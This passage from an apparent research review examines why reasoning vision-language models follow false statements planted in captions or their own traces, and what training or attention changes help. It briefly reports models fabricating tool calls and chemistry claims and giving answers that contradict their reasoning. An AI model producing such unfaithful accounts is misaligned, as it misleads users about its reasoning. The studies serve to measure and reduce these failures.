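The 12 comparisons covered four models, each on photographs, charts and printed mathematics. Nine showed no clear difference in attention to the image between traces that recovered and traces that went wrong. In the other three, attention was 30% to 36% higher in the traces that recovered. Two of those three were on photographs, where false sentences did the most damage, so attention was linked to recovery there in two of the four models. In the other two models, attention to the photographs was slightly higher in the traces that went wrong, though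 the difference was within the range of chance.

A model could attend to the image in general but neglect the object in question. For 159 photographs, the team knew where that object was. In MiMo-VL-7B, attention was about 3.9 times as dense there as elsewhere when the trace went wrong and 3.8 times when it recovered. In InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 1.5 and 3.1. Weaker attention to the object may therefore contribute to InternVL's errors, but it can't explain MiMo's.

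A model can also attend to an object without the relevant fact being easy to read from its activations. Lyu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the true answer, such as the colour of a pair of shorts, from the activations at the end of the false sentence. For InternVL, the classifiers were right 33% to 34% of the time, hardly better than the 29% from guessing based on the false answer alone. For MiMo, they were right 40% to 42% of the time, but on traces that went wrong they beat guessing by only about 5 points.

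The outcome also seems to depend on what the model writes next. At the last token of the false sentence, the network's leaning towards the true or false answer almost never distinguished traces that later recovered from those that didn't. Over the next 32 tokens, the two groups separated at every layer examined in InternVL and in the last few layers in MiMo.

Traces that ended in the false answer hardly ever contained any doubt about it. Two language models labelled a sample of traces, including 740 that ended in the false answer. One found a conflict with the image noted in 18 of those 740, and the other found it in 54. Most of the traces that recovered used the true fact without mentioning the false sentence.

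These findings are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Liu and colleagues compared two models, and then shorter and longer traces from one of them. Lyu and colleagues compared successful and failed traces from a single model just after the traces began, when attention had little time to fade. Attention may well fade over a long trace, but a model can be misled by a false statement before that happens.

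### Giving the image more weight

Changing a model's attention and seeing how its answers change is a better test than measuring attention alone. Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on image tokens in every layer of the two 8B models after the image swap. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 54.5% for Instruct and from 36.6% to 54.8% for Thinking, which closed the gap between them. This is the best evidence for the fading-attention explanation. Both models still scored well below what they achieved without an old trace, so the remedy is only partial.

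Lyu and colleagues had much less success with two ways of strengthening image attention in InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B. Recovery from the plain false sentence changed by −2.7 to +4.7 points, and only the largest change, in MiMo, was clearly different from zero.

The two teams changed different quantities, however. A network computes a score for each token, then turns the scores into weights proportional to e raised to the score. Shi and colleagues describe doubling the weights, while Lyu and colleagues multiplied the scores, by two in one method and by a smaller, varying factor in the other. Doubling a score of 1 multiplies the token's weight, relative to unchanged tokens, by about 2.7, but doubling a score of −1 multiplies it by about 0.37. Multiplying the scores can therefore take weight away from some image tokens, so the weak result is less decisive than it looks.

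The tests also had no models in common, and their misleading text differed in length. In VisualSwap it is a whole reasoning trace, which can take up a large share of the model's attention, while in the other test it is one sentence. Putting more weight on the image may help more when there is a lot of text to outweigh.

Even if increasing the weight on the image helps, that doesn't prove that faded attention was the original cause. The increase also reduces the old trace's relative weight, so it would help a model that was reusing the trace too. Weakening text in general doesn't help, though. In a variant that worded the false claim as a condition of the problem, Lyu and colleagues also reduced the weight on text tokens, and recovery fell by 5.9 points in InternVL and 12.0 in MiMo. The number of unfinished responses, out of 750, rose from 28 to 118 in InternVL and from 73 to 356 in MiMo.

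### Removing the evidence from the old trace

Fan and colleagues approached the problem from the text side. In the experiment where they deleted either the evidence or a similar amount of filler from the old trace, they also measured how strongly each model preferred the new image's answer to the old one:

preference = average log-probability per token of the new answer − the same average for the old answer

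Across the 16 models, deleting the evidence raised this preference by an average of 2.07, compared with 0.06 for deleting filler and 0.07 for deleting the stated final answer. For single-token answers, an increase of 2.07 makes the odds of the new answer over the old about eight times as high, while 0.06 makes them about 6% higher. Deleting evidence had a larger effect than deleting filler in every model. The more evidence the team deleted, the more often the model preferred the new answer.

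The order of the evidence also mattered, though less. Reversing the evidence sentences without deleting any raised the preference by 0.45 on average, and raised it in 14 of the 16 models. The models seem to rely partly on how each step in the old trace leads to the next, since order should make little difference if they used the trace only as a collection of separate facts.

Fading attention doesn't easily explain these results. Deleting filler shortens the text as much as deleting evidence does, so the length of the text can't be responsible. But evidence sentences may draw more attention than filler, and removing them would then leave more attention for the image.

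Fan and colleagues showed this reliance on text more clearly using cases where a model had correctly updated its answer despite the old trace. They deleted the evidence the model had just written about the new image, kept the image, and let the model continue. The old answer then appeared in 69.0% of responses, compared with 9.8% when the new evidence was kept. Without an old trace in the context, the same deletion raised the rate only from 1.3% to 7.2%. The models could still have read the answer from the image, but without the evidence they had written, they mostly went back to the answer in the old trace.

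Non-reasoning models also reuse what they wrote. Of the 16 models, only three were Thinking variants, and the rest were instruct models, base models, or models with their thinking mode turned off. In the two Qwen3-VL pairs, deleting the evidence instead of filler changed the preference by about the same amount in the Thinking and Instruct versions (2.8 and 2.6 for the 8B models, 3.0 and 3.1 for the 32B). In Kimi-VL, the effect was much larger in the Thinking version (2.9 compared with 1.6).

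### Blocking access to the old trace

Deleting evidence changes the text, so the team also tried hiding the old trace without deleting it. They added a new user message asking the model to answer from the current image. They then kept that message and the new answer from attending to the old trace by setting that attention to zero in every layer. They compared this with the ordinary test, in which the model continues its old response.

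Averaged over all cases from five models, the update rate (the share of responses with the new image's answer) rose from 35.28% to 53.61%, and the old-answer rate fell from 39.22% to 3.67%. The table's last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate because a few responses matched both answers.

| Model | Update rate, ordinary / blocked (%) | Old-answer rate, ordinary / blocked (%) | Neither answer, ordinary / blocked (%) |
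|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 23.6 / 42.3 | 41.2 / 9.7 | 35 / 48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 49.5 / 65.5 | 27.6 / 6.0 | 23 / 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 15.8 / 35.8 | 56.2 / 1.0 | 28 / 63 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 59.0 / 74.2 | 19.6 / 1.6 | 21 / 24 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 31.8 / 53.8 | 47.2 / 1.6 | 21 / 45 |

Blocking raised the Thinking models' update rates by 20 points at 8B and 22 at 32B, compared with 16 and 15 for their Instruct counterparts. But the Thinking models had failed to update more often without blocking, so their gains equaled a smaller share of those failures (24% and 32%, compared with 32% and 37% for the Instruct models). With blocking, the Thinking models still trailed by 30 points at 8B and 20 at 32B.

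With the old trace hidden, however, the Thinking models followed the cue no more often than the Instruct models. In the ordinary test, they had repeated the old answer about 28 points more often. Most of the remaining gap in updating comes from responses that matched neither answer, and the experiment's 256-token limit probably explains many of those. A model that continues a nearly finished response may reach an answer within that limit, but a Thinking model that starts again often won't.

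The new user message might also have contributed. An earlier experiment by Fan and colleagues gives a rough idea of its effect, because it added a new user turn but left the old trace visible. The update rates of the 8B and 32B Thinking models are 13 and 22 points higher with blocking than in that experiment, so most of the gain in updating seems to come from hiding the trace. But the new turn alone had already reduced the 8B Thinking model's old-answer rate to 7.0%, so most of the drop from 56.2% to 1.0% is not due to blocking.

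Preventing the new answer from attending to the old trace was not enough by itself. When the team did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B but still let the user's new message attend to the trace, the rate of old answers fell by 35 points, but updating didn't improve. The new message's tokens can absorb information from the trace and pass it on to the answer.

Blocking also made models lose the right answer in 17.6% of the cases where they had updated correctly in the ordinary test. The old trace may sometimes have contained useful working, such as the method for solving the problem.

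This experiment doesn't fully separate the explanations either, because hiding the trace shifts its attention weight to the remaining tokens, including the image tokens. Suppose the old trace had half the weight and the image had 4%. If the remaining tokens kept their relative weights, hiding the trace would raise the image's share to 8%, the same doubling Shi and colleagues tried. A cleaner test would hide the old trace but keep the image's weight at its previous level.

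### Prompting the model to check

If failing models rarely question a written claim, an obvious remedy is to prompt them to do so. Lyu and colleagues added the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image" after the planted statement. The gains were modest on photographs but larger for some weaker models on charts, where ERNIE-4.5-VL's recovery rate rose from 44.0% to 73.6% and InternVL3.5-8B's from 59.5% to 85.0%.

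But the same sentence lowered Qwen3.6-35B's recovery rate on charts from 83.3% to 68.8% and GLM-4.1V-9B's on mathematics from 81.6% to 68.1%. It also caused errors when the planted statement was true. Of the chart questions that Qwen3.6-35B had answered correctly after a true statement, it got only 79.6% right once the prompt to check followed. Some of that loss could be chance, since the team had selected questions the model got right the first time. But with a neutral sentence in place of the statement, which gives a better baseline, the model kept 98.9% of its correct answers, so most of the loss seems to come from the prompt to check.

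Lyu and colleagues call this over-correction and describe the stronger models as second-guessing valid steps. But Kimi-VL, one of the weakest models at recovering from false statements, also over-corrected, keeping only 77.6% of its correct chart answers after a true statement and the prompt to check.

Not all of these errors come from doubting something true. In one example, Qwen3.6-35B checked a true statement against the chart, confirmed it, and answered "True" instead of giving the difference between two numbers, as the question had asked. This mistake was less likely with photographs, where most questions asked for a single visible attribute, and every model kept at least 90% of its correct answers.

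The attention measurements also suggest why prompting a model to check has limited effect. In the four models examined, the prompt raised attention to the image for no more than about 30 tokens, whether or not the trace went on to correct the false claim.

### What each explanation predicts without an image

If fading attention to the image were the whole explanation, thinking should not make a model easier to mislead in text-only tasks, which have no image. SciAux found a larger drop with thinking on, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because thinking mode also had more correct answers to lose.

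More broadly, attention to any original source may fade, including a written passage at the start of the prompt. If so, models should also rely less on written evidence as their traces grow, even when they read it correctly at first.

The reuse explanation predicts that a false statement can mislead a model in text-only tasks too, whenever it gives the model a ready-made step towards an answer. The damage should depend on how easily the model can check that step. Consistent with this, models recovered far more often when Lyu and colleagues replaced a photograph with a written description. In one example, the planted sentence said that a boy's hair was long. With the photo, InternVL3.5-8B immediately answered "long". With the description, it used the words "short-haired" to correct itself.

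But written evidence helps only if the model consults it. Qwen3.6-35B did the opposite on the same question. It located the hair in the photo, examined its length and answered "short", but when given the description, it ended its reasoning right after the false sentence and answered "long".

Reuse could also explain why thinking hurt in SciAux, where the model could build on the false note without examining it, but mostly helped when users asked about a false claim directly. But this explanation was made after the fact and is loose enough to fit either result. A text-only version of the blocking experiment would test it. A model would reason about a question with a false note in the prompt, and researchers would then hide the parts of its trace that restate the note. If reuse of its own text causes the extra damage from thinking, hiding those parts should restore most of the lost accuracy,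 even with the note still in the prompt.

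## Does reasoning training cause it, or the length of the reasoning?

A Thinking model differs from its Instruct counterpart in both its training and how much it writes before answering. If long reasoning traces make a model easier to mislead, developers could cap their length without changing the training. A cap would do little if the training is the cause, but different training examples or rewards might help.

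### Changing the length with the weights fixed

Liu and colleagues, who found weaker perception in reasoning models, varied trace length in five of these models in three ways. A token budget cuts the reasoning off at a set number of tokens. To lengthen a trace, the software stops the model partway and appends the word "Wait", and the model carries on from there. Steering changes the network's activations instead. In each layer, the team averaged the activations over long traces and over short ones, then shifted the model along the difference:

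direction = average activation in long traces − average activation in short traces

steered activation = activation + α × direction

They varied α from −0.15 to 0.15, and higher values gave longer traces.

Scores generally rose with reasoning length and then fell, but the best length depended on the task. The models benefited from longer traces on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, but did best with short or moderate ones on MMHalu, which tests for hallucinations about images. Scores also fell when the team emptied the thinking block, so the best length for perception is short but not zero.

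These curves only cover lengths up to about 300 tokens for perception and 600 for reasoning, while newer models often write thousands of tokens on a mathematics problem. The steering direction may also reflect difficulty as well as length, because the team took the long and short traces from the test questions themselves, and harder questions tend to produce longer traces. The shift could therefore make a model behave as if a question were hard. None of the prompts contained a planted false statement.

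Longer reasoning isn't harmful on every task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* found that as models reasoned for longer, their accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks but fell on tasks designed to make it fall. On prompts containing invented terms, GPT-OSS hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low.

*PVFH-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of a misleading cue. Its hardest questions presuppose something that would be plausible in the image but isn't there. Across five models, average accuracy on these questions fell from 60.93% without explicit reasoning to 40.16% with it. This is stronger evidence against reasoning than the caption and decoy experiments. But the comparison only covers questions with a false premise, so part of the difference could be a general loss of perception that would also appear on questions without one.

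False premises also made the traces longer in that benchmark, so long traces may accompany errors without causing them, as with the lookalike passages in NoisyBench. Only an experiment that controls trace length directly, as Liu and colleagues did, can show whether length causes the errors, and nobody has yet run one with false captions.

### Which stage of training matters

Liu and colleagues also compared training methods on four perception benchmarks. The base models did best, followed by models trained by reinforcement learning alone, and then by models that went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

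In one of their examples, the models were asked whether a shoe is tied. OpenVLThinker, which went through both training stages, reasoned that someone was tying the laces and concluded that the shoe was already tied. Ocean-R1, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, identified the same action and concluded that the shoe wasn't tied yet. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on worked solutions teaches a rigid style of reasoning that interferes with perception.

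However, this comparison also doesn't separate the effect of training from that of length. On the team's own set of perception questions, the four 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 62.0% accuracy and 120 tokens, while the two trained with both stages averaged 57.5% and 175 tokens. The smaller models don't follow the same order. The one trained with both stages scored 50.6%, and the two trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 48.7% and 52.8%. Different groups built these models from different data, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't retrain any of them.

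For text, the order seems to be reversed. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy, calculated from the published scores.

| Training | Pairs | Change on SimpleQA (points) | Change on TriviaQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
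| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models with the full pipeline improved on both tests. Yao and colleagues link the losses in the other groups to two problems. Some models repeated one flawed line of reasoning in different words, and some gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning.

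MiMo-7B-RL-Zero had the largest loss, scoring 15.5% on TriviaQA compared with 45.4% for its base model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics is unlikely to erase that many facts, so it seems more plausible that the model failed to produce usable answers. The full-pipeline group doesn't isolate the effect of training either, because its Qwen3-32B entry compares the same weights with thinking on and off, which measures the effect of the reasoning trace.

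The two studies contradict each other less sharply than they seem to, because one tests perception and the other tests recall, and because the category "fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning" includes models as different as DeepSeek-R1 and academic models fine-tuned on a few thousand examples.

Even for text, studies disagree about whether the full pipeline helps. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found far more hallucination in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3 on three benchmarks, but R1 was more accurate than V3 in Yao and colleagues' tests. Both results could be right, because Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, and a model that declines to answer less often can give more correct answers and more wrong ones, as o3 did on PersonQA. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, concludes that such comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the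 data, rewards and optimisation all change together.

### Invented tools

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment with software tools that a model can call, such as a clock or a weather service. Models received requests that they couldn't fulfil with the tools they had. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A model counted as hallucinating if it made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one. Like a question about a missing image, the request assumes something that isn't there, though it contains no false statement that the model could check against evidence.

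The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks, and hallucination rose as training went on. To see whether the model had just learned to overuse tools, they trained it on school mathematics problems without tools, and hallucinated tool use rose again.

Two further experiments help separate the effect of training from that of the reasoning trace. In the first, the team switched thinking on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their training. In the second, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the tool tasks twice, with the same data, reward and settings, but required a thinking step in only one run.

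| Model and setting | Hallucination, no tool (%) | Hallucination, irrelevant tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off / on | 4.1 / 5.4 | 36.2 / 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 5.1 / 8.8 | 46.6 / 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| The same, trained without a thinking step | 41.4 | 63.6 |
| The same, trained with a thinking step | 90.2 | 100.0 |

Thinking raised the rate in all four comparisons within Qwen3, but each figure is based on 296 requests, and only the 8B model's increase with an irrelevant tool is clearly larger than chance would explain. With no tools, the same model's increase was about four responses.

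The training runs show a much larger difference. Reinforcement learning raised hallucination by 45 to 55 points with a thinking step and by 7 to 9 points without one. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step matters more than reinforcement learning in general. But the run with thinking also learned the task better, as its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the run without thinking. If the training tasks usually came with a suitable tool, a model that learned them thoroughly would also have learned to expect one. Comparing the two runs at equal reward would test this.

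The experiment also tested each model only in the mode it was trained in, with thinking either on or off. Turning thinking off in the model that trained with it would show whether the habit depends on the reasoning trace or is now in the weights. Both causes may contribute, and thinking during training seems to do more harm than turning it on afterwards.

### Rewards that never require doubt

According to the usual explanation, training would make a model less likely to challenge statements in its prompt because the reward depends on the final answer and the training questions are sound. Accepting every statement in the prompt therefore doesn't reduce the reward, while challenging them sometimes leads the model to abandon a correct answer.

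A simple calculation shows how much depends on the training data. Suppose a share f of training questions contains a false statement, and a model that trusts it always gets those questions wrong. A model that checks recovers a share r of them, but loses a share e of the questions where the statement was true. Checking earns more reward when

f × r > (1 − f) × e

If checking catches 80% of false statements and spoils 5% of answers based on true ones, it raises average reward once more than about 6% of the questions contain a false statement. If no questions contain one, checking only lowers reward.

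Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, provide the best evidence for this explanation, though they studied questions with missing rather than false information. They trained four models by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. After ordinary training, the models almost stopped answering "I don't know" to unanswerable problems. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that a language model had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition, and rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to these.

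After training that included these problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of unanswerable problems in a separate mathematics test, compared with 8% after ordinary training. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although this training used only mathematics problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to decline unanswerable mathematics problems.

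As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became more cautious, its accuracy on answerable school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%, and on one set of competition problems from 57% to 50%. The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every one would have scored perfectly. Yin and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained their tool-using model to prefer honest responses. Its hallucination rate with no tools fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its reward on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Instructing the model not to use tools it didn't have reduced hallucination only to 87.5%.

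The explanation fits false captions better than errors in a model's own reasoning. Even when every training question is sound, the reward favours models that catch their own mistakes, as R1-Zero's habit of checking its work shows. Most of this training uses text, and text-only reasoning models do usually recover from a planted error. Perhaps the habit doesn't carry over to images, and models need separate practice at checking a sentence against a photo.

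### Practice with true and false captions

If clean training data makes models easier to mislead, adding false statements to it should help. Zhao and colleagues at Apple trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on about 47,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, with or without a small set of geometry problems. In one version, they left 60% of the counting and spatial questions unchanged. The rest came with a wrong caption, a correct caption, a wrong opening to the thinking trace or a correct opening, at 10% each. They included correct statements so that the model couldn't succeed by distrusting every caption and opening.

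The training brought accuracy with wrong captions close to its normal level, while models trained without these additions still became much less accurate. It helped less when the reasoning trace had a wrong opening, although the training included wrong openings as often as wrong captions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models are strongly conditioned to continue from any existing reasoning, but treat a caption as optional background.

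The algorithm may also make recovery harder to learn. It scores attempts at a question only relative to one another, so a model that follows the false opening every time learns nothing from that question. Reinforcement learning can make occasional recoveries more frequent, but it can't easily create them.

The traces became less reliable as accuracy improved, more often reaching a conclusion that differed from the final answer. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving credit only when the answer was correct and agreed with the trace. Combined with the added captions and openings, this reward taught the model to go along with the correct ones, because doing so produced a correct answer and a matching trace without any need to check the image.

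Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed, sometimes more than they did between training sets. The improvement with wrong captions is large enough to take seriously, but smaller effects in this experiment, or in any study of a single fine-tuned model, could be due to chance.

### Practice in recovering

Lyu and colleagues addressed errors in the trace more directly, using supervised fine-tuning to teach two models to recover from them. Each example began with a false sentence about an image, followed by reasoning that checked the image and reached the correct answer. The team excluded the false sentence from the training objective, so the models learned only from the reasoning.

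Any extra training on such images might help, so the team also trained a control version of each model on the same questions, but with a true opening sentence and ordinary reasoning. The table gives results on new questions, pooled over photographs, charts and printed mathematics. The last column is what remains after the first two.

| Model and training | Correct after false sentence (%) | Followed false sentence (%) | Other outcome (%) |
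|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, original | 61.1 | 27.3 | 11.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, control | 69.6 | 12.9 | 17.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, recovery | 88.4 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, original | 70.3 | 21.5 | 8.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, control | 58.8 | 12.5 | 28.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, recovery | 85.2 | 2.5 | 12.3 |

Recovery training raised accuracy by 27.3 points in InternVL and 14.9 in MiMo. Compared with the control versions, the gains were 18.8 and 26.3 points. The MiMo comparison overstates the benefit, because control training more than tripled that model's share of wrong or unfinished answers unrelated to the false sentence. Cue following is less distorted by this problem, and it fell by 8.2 points in InternVL and 10.0 in MiMo relative to the controls.

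The control versions also followed the false sentence much less than the original models did, even though their training included no false sentences. So much of the improvement came from further practice with the material rather than from seeing errors corrected.

The trained models also recovered from false sentences with wording they hadn't practised. When the false sentence began with "Looking at the image", which usually makes recovery harder, InternVL still answered 87.3% of questions correctly and MiMo 82.8%. After a true sentence, both kept more than 93% of their correct answers, so they hadn't just learned to reject whatever came first. But all the tests used one planted sentence at the start of the trace, so it is unknown whether the training would help with a long trace that supports the wrong answer throughout, as in VisualSwap.

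Fine-tuning doesn't always help with misleading context. When Lee and colleagues, who reported the large drops from distracting passages, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a broad set of examples with distractors, its score on questions with lookalike passages fell from 24.6 to 16.7. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites existing skills. Lyu and colleagues used narrower examples that demonstrated the step the models had been leaving out.

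### Rewarding true claims in the trace

Zhao and colleagues' consistency reward checked whether the trace agreed with the answer, but not whether the trace was true. Truth is hard to check in most subjects, but in chemistry a program can tell whether a molecule contains a particular group of atoms. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) used this to check the traces of a model called Chem-R in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*. They counted a claim about a group as fabricated if the group was absent from the question's molecule, the model's answer and, where there was one, the reference answer.

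The underlying language model fabricated 34.7% of its claims before any chemistry training. Fine-tuning on worked chemistry solutions reduced this to 22.1%, and reinforcement learning for correct answers left it at 22.6%. The team then continued the reinforcement learning but rewarded a correct answer only if the trace contained no fabricated claims. The rate fell to 4.3%, while task performance held up and the traces stayed about as long.

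In this case, rewarding only the answer didn't cause the fabrication but did nothing to discourage it. That fits the weak link between correct answers and accurate reasoning, as about 31% of Chem-R's exactly correct answers on one task came with at least one fabricated claim. The result also counts against length as the main cause, since the traces became far more accurate without getting shorter.

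It is weaker evidence of whether a model can be misled. When Li and colleagues replaced a true claim in a chemistry model's reasoning trace with a false one, only 1% to 11% of correct answers became wrong, depending on the model and task. When they made the same change in the question, 16% to 78% became wrong. The chemistry models mostly ignored false claims in their own traces, whereas vision-language models often follow a false sentence about a photo.

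Lee and colleagues' reward for identifying useful information in the trace helped Qwen3-30B much less than it helped Qwen3-4B. With lookalike passages, Qwen3-30B scored 41.6 before training, 42.3 after training on answers alone, and 44.4 after training with the added reward.

### Is the gap inherent in reasoning?

After recovery training, Lyu and colleagues' models still reason before answering, but they follow the planted sentence less than 5% of the time. This result and the closed models' resistance to false captions suggest that much of the weakness comes from what current training leaves out.

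But training that makes reasoning models harder to mislead may not close their gap with instruct models. None of these teams gave an instruct model the same training. If an instruct model improved just as much, the reasoning model would still be easier to mislead.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* recommends starting every run from the same checkpoint, assigning rewards at random, holding the data and computing budget fixed, and repeating the runs with several seeds. Researchers could apply this design to the question by training some runs with a thinking step and some without, including false statements in the training data for half of each group, and testing all of them at several trace lengths. If clean training data is the cause, the gap should shrink in the runs trained with false statements, even when the traces are long. If length is the cause, the gap should shrink whenever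 the traces are short, regardless of training.
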